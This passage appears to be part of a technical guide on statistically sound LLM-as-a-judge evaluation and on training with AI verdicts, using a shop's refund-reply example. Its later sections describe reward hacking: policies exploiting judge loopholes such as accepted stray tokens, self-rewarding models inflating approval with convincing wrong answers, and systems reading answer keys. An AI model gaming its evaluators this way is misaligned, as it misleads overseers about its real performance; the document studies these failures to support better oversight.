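Whether a reply follows the refund policy is a different kind of question, because each reply is simply right or wrong. A judge can make two kinds of mistake here. The *false-positive rate*, a, is the share of wrong replies that it approves. The *false-negative rate*, b, is the share of right replies that it rejects. If θ is the true share of right replies, the judge approves on average a share

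p = (1 − b)θ + a(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect evaluators such as diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The correction requires a + b to be less than 1, which means the judge approves right replies more often than wrong ones.

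Suppose employees check 200 randomly chosen replies against the policy, and the judge scores the same replies:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right replies | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Wrong replies | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The estimated false-positive rate is 24/80, or 30%, and the false-negative rate is 12/120, or 10%. The judge then scores 2,000 other replies and approves 66% of them. The corrected score is (0.66 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10), or 60%.

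This estimate is uncertain both because the 2,000 replies are a sample and because the shop estimated the error rates from only 200 labels. With n verdicts, m₀ replies that employees marked wrong and m₁ that they marked right, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

The three terms in the square brackets are 0.00011, 0.00042 and 0.00027. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.0022, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 9.3 points. The shop should therefore report 60%, with an interval from 51% to 69%. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would only reduce the margin to 8.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled set.

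If the shop treats every verdict as correct, the raw score of 66% has a margin of 2.1 points, so the interval excludes 60%. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates, using 200 human labels and 1,000 verdicts. Their corrected intervals, which include a small-sample adjustment, contained the true score about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few values of the true score.

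A judge like this also makes improvements look smaller. If a new model raises the true share of correct replies from 50% to 60%, the judge's approval rate rises only from 60% to 66%. The approval rate is too high when fewer than 75% of replies are correct and too low when more are.

### When human labels alone do better

The 200 employee labels already give an estimate without the judge. Employees marked 120 of the replies correct, or 60%, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. The corrected judge's margin was 9.3 points, so adding 2,000 verdicts made the shop's answer less precise. The correction uses the employee labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of correct replies among them.

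Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge has lower variance than human labels alone. Suppose the judge's two error rates are equal, its verdicts are unlimited, and the number of human labels is large. If the judge is right less than 85.4% of the time, it doesn't have lower variance at any true score. If it is right 90% of the time, it has lower variance when the true score is between 17% and 83%. At 95%, that range widens to between 6% and 94%.

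On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, none of the seven judges tested met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

The correction still removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time for all six models. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

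Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, makes fuller use of the human labels. It starts from the judge's average on the large set and adds the average gap between human labels and verdicts on the small set. The judge approved 132 of the 200 labelled replies (66%) and employees approved 60%, so the gap is −6 points and the estimate is again 60%. A refined version blends this estimate with the human-only estimate, using the weights that give the lowest variance.

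| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 verdicts, uncorrected | 66% | ±2.1 points |
| Verdicts corrected by error rates | 60% | ±9.3 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Refined prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±5.5 points |

The combined method is the best choice here because the labelled replies are a random sample of the ones the shop wants to measure. Reusing old labels can bias it. Suppose the labelled replies came from an older model that was right half the time, and the judge's error rates have not changed. The judge approved 60% of the older model's replies, so the combined method subtracts 10 points from the judge's approval rate. If a new model is right 80% of the time, the judge approves 78% of its replies, and the combined method gives 68%. The error-rate correction gives the right answer, 80%.

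That advantage disappears if the new model makes more convincing mistakes. If the judge approves 50% of its wrong replies instead of 30%, it approves 82% of replies overall, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 87%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another estimator that includes the judge's error rates and can let them vary by kind of output. It is safer for the shop to label a fresh random sample from every model it compares.

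### How many human labels a judge can save

The saving from an AI judge depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the reference labels. According to Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, even an unlimited number of verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the shop's example, ρ² is 0.385, so the 200 labels are worth at most 325. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if it uses only right-or-wrong scores and randomly chosen labels.

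Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's verdicts agree with the reference at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels an evaluation needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 replies right and the judge's verdicts are also correct on 90. The judge could be correct on 90 by approving every reply, but its verdicts would then be uninformative. At best, it rejects all 10 wrong replies and 10 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. With this judge, each human label is worth as much as 1.8 would be without it. This figure approaches the limit of 2 as the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy.

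Comparing the judge's agreement with the model's score is most natural when judging is about as hard as doing the task. If checking a reply is much easier than writing it, or the team has enough data to train a specialised judge, the judge can save more ground-truth labels. Dorner and colleagues show that for prediction-powered inference, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each ground-truth label as useful as up to four without the judge. Sampling separately from different kinds of question can also help, but in their experiments with strong models it rarely raised the gain above a factor of two.

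In practice the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading judges scored the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. These models are old, and newer judges may do better on the same tests, but the mathematical limit still applies whenever its conditions hold.

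Dorner and colleagues also show that a fairly accurate judge can rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge uses its own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Models A and B both answer those 80 questions correctly, but A gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 15. On those 20 questions, the judge gives credit only for wrong answers. It therefore scores A at 95% and B at 85%, although their true scores are 85% and 95%.

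### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

A model acting as a judge is likely to miss a mistake that it would make itself. Earlier research found that models favour their own outputs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues asked whether judges also favour other models whose answers resemble the judge's own (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025).

To compare two models, they had to allow for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

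similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Take two models that are each right on 80% of questions with four options. They would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, for a total of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is 0.42. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give each option.)

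Goel and colleagues had 9 AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. They measured the models' similarity to the judges separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because strong models resemble strong judges. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

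These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores. Goel and colleagues point out that showing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. But shared mistakes are a plausible explanation. If a judge accepts wrong answers because it would make the same mistakes, its false-positive rate depends on which model it is judging.

Suppose the shop compares two models that write replies. Model A makes the same voucher mistakes as the judge, so the judge approves 70% of its wrong replies. Model B makes different mistakes, and the judge approves only 20% of its wrong replies. The judge rejects 10% of right replies from either model.

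| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of right replies | 60% | 70% |
| Share the judge approves | 82% | 69% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 81% | 49% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 60% | 70% |

The judge scores model A 13 points above model B, although A is worse. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates pooled across the two models widens the gap to about 31 points. The correction ranks the models correctly only when it uses a separate set of error rates for each model, which requires human labels for each. Even then, A's score needs more labels than B's for the same precision, because the judge approves A's wrong replies at almost the same rate as its right ones.

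A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it judges. Goel and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of 130 models with those of similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that the mistakes were more alike among more accurate models. Kim's study of shared errors found the same pattern. All 130 models date from early 2025 or before, so the strength of the trend may have changed. The shop can measure the effect directly by comparing how often its judge approves each model's wrong replies.

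### Tests for replacing human annotators

Some researchers use a formal test to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators, the people who supply labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, compare how well the model and the omitted annotator agree with the remaining annotators.
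3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the omitted annotator, with an allowance for the higher cost of human work.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests.

The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. In experiments with six language models on ten data sets, closed models such as GPT-4o did best and passed on eight data sets.

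This procedure requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. Its test repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement among the labels before and after. By default, the model passes if the replacement would raise disagreement by no more than about 10%, after allowing for sampling error. With a standard reasoning prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. They passed in 95 when Omar and colleagues chose the best of several prompts for each model, though choosing after seeing the results makes a chance pass more likely.

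A model that passes the test preserves the view the annotators share about as well as a typical annotator does. That is useful evidence if the shop's annotators represent its customers and the shop wants to know whether people find its replies polite. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2. They also warn that a model can pass without matching the views of a smaller group, and suggest testing such groups separately.

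When the reference is a fact, the annotators may all be wrong about it. Suppose three annotators check 100 replies, 10 of which concern vouchers. All three misunderstand the voucher rule and get those 10 wrong. On the other 90, each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. Judge X misunderstands the voucher rule in the same way but is right about the other 90 replies, and judge Y is right about all 100.

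| | Agreement with an employee | Accuracy against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Another employee | 83.8% | 81% |
| Judge X | 91% | 90% |
| Judge Y | 81% | 100% |

X agrees with the employees more often than they agree with each other, so with enough items it would pass either test. Y could fail because it is right about vouchers. Replacing one of three employees with Y would raise disagreement on the panel by about 12%, which exceeds a 10% allowance. AlpacaEval's figures are ambiguous in the same way, since GPT-4 and the human majority both preferred longer answers.

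A test that compares an AI judge with one annotator doesn't show that the judge can replace a panel. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A judge that is right 85% of the time is more accurate than each annotator but less accurate than the panel. If it always repeats its answers, a majority vote of three copies is still right only 85% of the time.

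A judge that passes the test on one model's outputs may do worse on another's, because the new model may share more of the judge's mistakes. The shop should therefore run the test on replies from the model it wants to evaluate. To catch mistakes that the employees and the judge share, someone who has not seen their answers should check a random sample of replies against the written policy, including replies that everyone agrees on.

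## Training on AI verdicts

Once the shop has a judge, it can use the verdicts to train the model that writes its replies. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more replies to each of several thousand emails.
2. The judge decides which reply in each pair is better.
3. A *reward model* learns from these comparisons to give any reply a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the writing model so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

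Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. Some methods train it without a reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and others use the judge's score as the reward.

The first three steps resemble ordinary training on labels, so the earlier analysis applies to them with little change. The fourth step changes which replies the judge scores, so the analysis needs an addition to cover it.

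### From human comparisons to AI ones

Developers first used this procedure with human comparisons and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. People supplied a short list of principles, and a language model used them to give feedback on outputs. One motive was to supervise AI systems that might match or exceed people at some tasks, and another was to avoid collecting new human labels each time the objective changed.

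*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback on summarization and two kinds of dialogue, and found that the resulting policies performed about equally well. AI feedback improved a policy even when the judge was the same model the policy started from.

AI feedback has since been used for more than replacing human comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its use in *rubric-based rewards*, where a judge scores each output against written criteria. This allows reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers no program can check. For the shop, the criteria might be that a reply gives the right refund deadline and answers the customer's question.

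*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score in such training as

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

*Reward hacking* then means that training raises the bias term while the true reward stays flat or falls.

### What a reward model averages out

A typical reward model gives the two replies scores r₁ and r₂ and assumes that

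P(reply 1 wins) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If the judge prefers the first reply 80% of the time, the reward model's scores for the two replies should differ by 1.39. If a quarter of all verdicts flip at random, the first reply wins only 65% of comparisons and the gap shrinks to 0.62. The reward model still ranks the replies correctly if it has enough comparisons.

Finer verdicts, which allow options such as "about equal", reduce the number of comparisons a reward model needs, for the same reason that soft labels do. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that such options leave the learning target unchanged and reduce sampling error, provided the verdicts are right on average. Suppose 80% of customers would prefer the first reply, and a verdict is scored 1 if it favors that reply, 0 if it favors the other and 0.5 if it rates them about equal. A verdict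 that is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 has a variance of 0.16. A verdict that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 has the same average but a variance of 0.06.

Whether the verdicts are right on average matters more than how many there are. If the judge consistently favours long replies, the reward model learns to reward length, and more verdicts only make it learn this bias more precisely.

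A judge's random errors can also do lasting harm. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons learns some of these errors and repeats them throughout the policy's training, so part of the judge's variance becomes bias in the reward model.

### Scattered and patterned mistakes

Policies also learn patterned mistakes more readily than scattered ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 runs that trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned half a point.

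When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy usually memorised it for that question only. Judges accepted their own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 on new ones.

A judge's doubts about a whole category did spread to questions outside the training set. One judge accepted only answers that it scored above 0.98, which was strict enough to make the policy abstain. It rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals in this category that it had known before, none of which had appeared in training. It still knew most of them, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the refused questions.

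To test the cause, they copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold and changed only the 12 verdicts. Accepting all 12 answers led to refusals on 5% of the known capitals, and rejecting all 12 led to refusals on 90%.

The policies also came close to learning a judge's most common verdict for each category, even when its verdicts were mixed. When Llama named a capital correctly, another judge rejected the answer 46% of the time for present-day countries and 84% of the time for former ones. The policy trained on that judge's verdicts refused 5% of the present-day capitals and 89% of the former ones. As with the shop's exchange emails, the damage was not visible in the overall figures, because policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused about as many known answers in total.

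### Choosing the best of 16

In the cases so far, the judge's mistakes matter as much in training as they did in the measurement, but this changes when training selects outputs based on the judge's scores.

Suppose the quality of the shop's draft replies follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model writes 16 drafts, and the shop sends the one with the highest score. With a perfect judge, the chosen reply has an average quality of 1.77, the expected maximum of 16 draws.

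Suppose two imperfect judges score the replies. The noisy judge adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The biased judge adds no noise but rewards a trait unrelated to quality, such as how warmly the reply thanks the customer. That trait also has a standard deviation of 1.

In both cases the score is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. Quality contributes half of that and the other part contributes half, so both judges select replies with an average quality of 1.25. Averaging several verdicts per draft separates them:

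| Verdicts averaged per draft | Quality chosen by the noisy judge | Quality chosen by the biased judge | Trait in the biased judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 1.71 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The biased judge's average error over all drafts is zero, because it underrates cool replies as much as it overrates warm ones. But it overrates the replies it selects by an average of 1.25, so measuring its average error on ordinary drafts would understate its bias on the selected ones. Asking it to score the selected replies again wouldn't reveal the problem either, because its average would stay at 2.50, whereas the noisy judge's would fall from 2.50 to 1.25.

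The damage grows if the trait varies more than quality does. If warmth varies three times as much as quality and the judge is the same, the reply it picks from 16 has an average quality of only 0.56 and an average warmth of 5.0. Training can produce this difference in spread, because a model may learn to write warmer replies much more easily than better ones.

Zhou (2026) ran a similar selection on real programs in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them without running them. With one solution per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points above the share that passed the tests. When the judge chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

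Length is the best-known trait of this kind. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to choose the best of 16 answers. The average length of an answer rose from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but both the human and the AI raters in the study tended to prefer longer answers.

### Which mistake a policy finds first

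A policy can exploit a judge's mistake only if it sometimes produces the output that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two requirements in a measure called *exposure*:

exposure = outputs per training step × share showing the pattern × share of those the judge wrongly accepts

Suppose the policy writes 256 outputs per step. If 2% of them show pattern A and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy gets about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step from A. If 0.5% show pattern B and the judge accepts 90% of those, it gets about 1.2 from B. The policy should exploit A first, even though the judge is worse at rejecting B.

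Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with judges that compared each answer with a reference. Some judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit such a pattern. The first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure, though in six of those runs the judge accepted another pattern more often. All 12 runs used hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward among several attempts and so has a large effect on training.

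A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge was right 97.9% of the time and another 93.3%, but on hard problems policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run.

The researchers had taught the policies these patterns beforehand, because the original model almost never produced them. Without that preparation, no policy exploited the judge within 300 steps. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which mistake a policy will exploit first than of how often exploitation happens in ordinary training. They also don't establish which mistake a policy will exploit later, since in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first.

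### Models that reward themselves

A policy can also judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one three times. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

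| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became better at judging as well as answering, whereas a fixed reward model cannot improve during training. But most of the improvement in judging came before the first self-rewarding round, when training on examples based on human rankings raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The rise in win rate is hard to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length. In a blind evaluation on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred the later models. Scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests fell slightly.

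Zhou's results are much worse. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its answers without an answer key, and trained on its own verdicts. After two rounds, the share of its answers that it approved had risen from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy had fallen from 21% to 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's approval did not become inflated.

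Correcting for the judge's error rates would have failed here. Before training, the judge approved about 65% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones. With these rates, the correction turns the initial approval rate of 72% into the true accuracy of 21%. After training, the same rates would turn the approval rate of 94% into an estimated accuracy of about 92%. But by then the judge was approving 91% of wrong answers, because the policy had learned to write more convincing ones.

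Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the policy answer without step-by-step reasoning. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate policy has a smaller maximum gap. When the policy could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only 9 points. The effect also varied between runs. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

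Zhou's results probably differ from Yuan's partly because the judges differed in quality. Yuan's model had learned from human rankings how to judge, whereas Zhou's could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The tasks also differed, and Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of self-rewarding. They left open whether reward hacking could occur in their method.

### Judges that favour related models

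A judge may prefer its own outputs to those of other models or people, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) calls *self-preference*. This isn't always a mistake, because a strong model's own answer may be the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified from harmful self-preference and finds that much of capable models' self-preference is justified. The harmful kind appears mainly on questions the judge itself answers badly. Stronger models answer fewer questions badly, but when they do, they are more biased toward their own answers.

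Training on human data can reduce a model's preference for its own output. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models became less biased towards their own summaries after further training, and the bias fell most when the training data came from people. The larger model kept more of its bias.

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another.

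Their leakage score compares a successor's win rate under the related judge with its average under both judges in a pair. If it wins 60% of comparisons under the related judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the related judge's figure is 20% higher. The score for a pair is the average over its two successors. For Mistral-7B successors of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how the judge was connected to the training data:

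| Connection between judge and training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series of the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between pairs of answers | 5.2% |

The setup in the last row is the closest to training on verdicts. A model that only chooses between answers seems to pass on less of its style than one that writes them, though it could pass on more over many rounds of optimization. The effect also depended on the models, and was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama.

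These scores measure how much the judges favoured certain answers, but not whether they were wrong to, because the main experiment had no independent measure of quality. GPT-4o's successor may really have been better on the qualities that GPT-4o scores highly. But style explains part of the effect. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers that another model had rewritten to remove their style but keep their content, the score between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

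The judges could not reliably recognise their own successors' answers, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest won't reliably reveal one. The shop should avoid evaluating a policy with the judge that trained it or a closely related model.

### Consistent AI verdicts against noisy human ones

AI verdicts are useful because they are cheap and vary little. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a team that can afford only a few thousand human comparisons will train a noisy reward model. But AI errors are more consistent than human ones, so collecting more verdicts doesn't remove them, and training can enlarge them.

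Suppose, in a variant of the best-of-16 example, that human verdicts have no consistent error but have noise with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging nine of them reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 1, so the chosen reply has an average quality of 1.25. One verdict from the biased AI judge gives the same average quality, so the AI judge is the better choice if the shop can't afford nine human verdicts per draft. But if training triples the spread in warmth, the AI judge's choice has an average quality of 0.56, no better than with a single human verdict.

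Dubois and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback by training policies on human and AI comparisons and having crowd workers compare the results with an OpenAI model. They measured variance as the disagreement between one verdict and the majority of three:

| Source of the comparisons | Variance | Win rate with human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.35 | 55% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 0.10 | 50% |
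| 13 AI judges, with a quarter of verdicts flipped at random | 0.43 | 43% |
| No training on comparisons | | 44% |

Among AI judges, the consistent one was clearly better. But human comparisons produced the best policy despite having more than three times GPT-4's variance, which suggests that GPT-4's consistent differences from human taste made its policy worse. The five-point gap is only about two standard errors, and the evaluation may favour the human comparisons, because the same group of crowd workers supplied them and rated the results. AI verdicts were far cheaper, so a team with a fixed budget could collect many more of them.

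The study also found that heavy optimization against human comparisons first raised the win rate and then lowered it. When all the comparisons came from GPT-4, the win rate did not fall, but GPT-4 also rated the outputs in that test. If the policy had learned to exploit GPT-4's mistakes, those ratings would not have shown a decline.

Verdicts can also be consistent without matching what people do. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares real users' behaviour on online platforms with the qualities that language models associate with higher engagement. The models' preferences were internally consistent but did not always match users' behaviour, and the models may have given too much weight to explicitly logical presentation.

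Human verdicts have consistent errors too. Zhou cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which both people and preference models preferred convincingly written answers to correct ones. Zhou also cites research by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. Replacing an AI judge with people therefore doesn't remove consistent errors on tasks where people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one.

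On present evidence, consistent AI verdicts are the better choice when optimization is light and someone can check a sample of the outputs. When nobody can check, their consistency is a disadvantage, because repeating a verdict does not reveal whether it is wrong.

### Adding judges, reasoning, tools and audits

Adding unrelated judges provides only limited help. Zhou required judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, to approve an answer unanimously. In one of the runs with the Qwen policy, the panel approved 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The latter is lower than the 91% for the policy judging itself, but the panel also rejected over a third of the right answers. Training against the panel raised its approval of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen judge not used in training also approved wrong answers more often. Yue and Vance likewise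 found that a majority vote of five judges removed 85% to 95% of the capitals of former states, because the judges rejected the same ones.

More reasoning can help if it makes the judge rely less on the answer it sees. When asked to recompute each answer, Zhou's judge still approved 72% of the wrong ones. It approved only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A stricter version, used as the training reward, hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem, and it approved none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy did not become more accurate, but the verdicts on its answers were no longer inflated.

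This method worked because the judge, unlike the policy, could reason step by step and solved 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, answering first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but hurt one with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The judge's own mistakes remain, as the title of *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) says. If the judge and the policy misunderstand the voucher rule in the same way, the judge will write down the same wrong answer as the policy and approve it. The method also requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out most customer replies.

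Tools can supply facts that neither model has. *Anyprefer* (2025) gives the judge external tools because a model that rewards itself may amplify its own biases. The shop's judge could look up the order and the refund policy before scoring a reply, which would catch a wrong deadline but not excessive warmth. If the policy being trained can also read files, it may find the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that systems that read the answer key scored 100% on six sets of tests, while runs that didn't read it scored between 35% and 89%.

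Human audits remain the most direct check, but the policy changes during training, so the shop should have people score fresh replies throughout. Before training starts, it can sample the policy's replies, group them by visible patterns, and multiply how common each pattern is by how often the judge wrongly approves it. The patterns with the highest products deserve attention first.

A judge improved using one audit needs a second audit to test it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge's prompt reached 80% agreement on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 52% on the full set of 54, most of which a model had labelled. Human labels can still make a large difference. Of the methods Li and colleagues tried for reducing a judge's favouritism, adjusting its scores with a held-out set worked best, cutting their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing the prompt alone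 did not help.

All of these audits need people who can recognise a good output. When people can't, developers can test the judge on easier tasks with known answers, but they then have to assume that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on harder tasks. Optimizing for the judge's verdicts makes that assumption weaker, because it favours the outputs that the judge overrates most.
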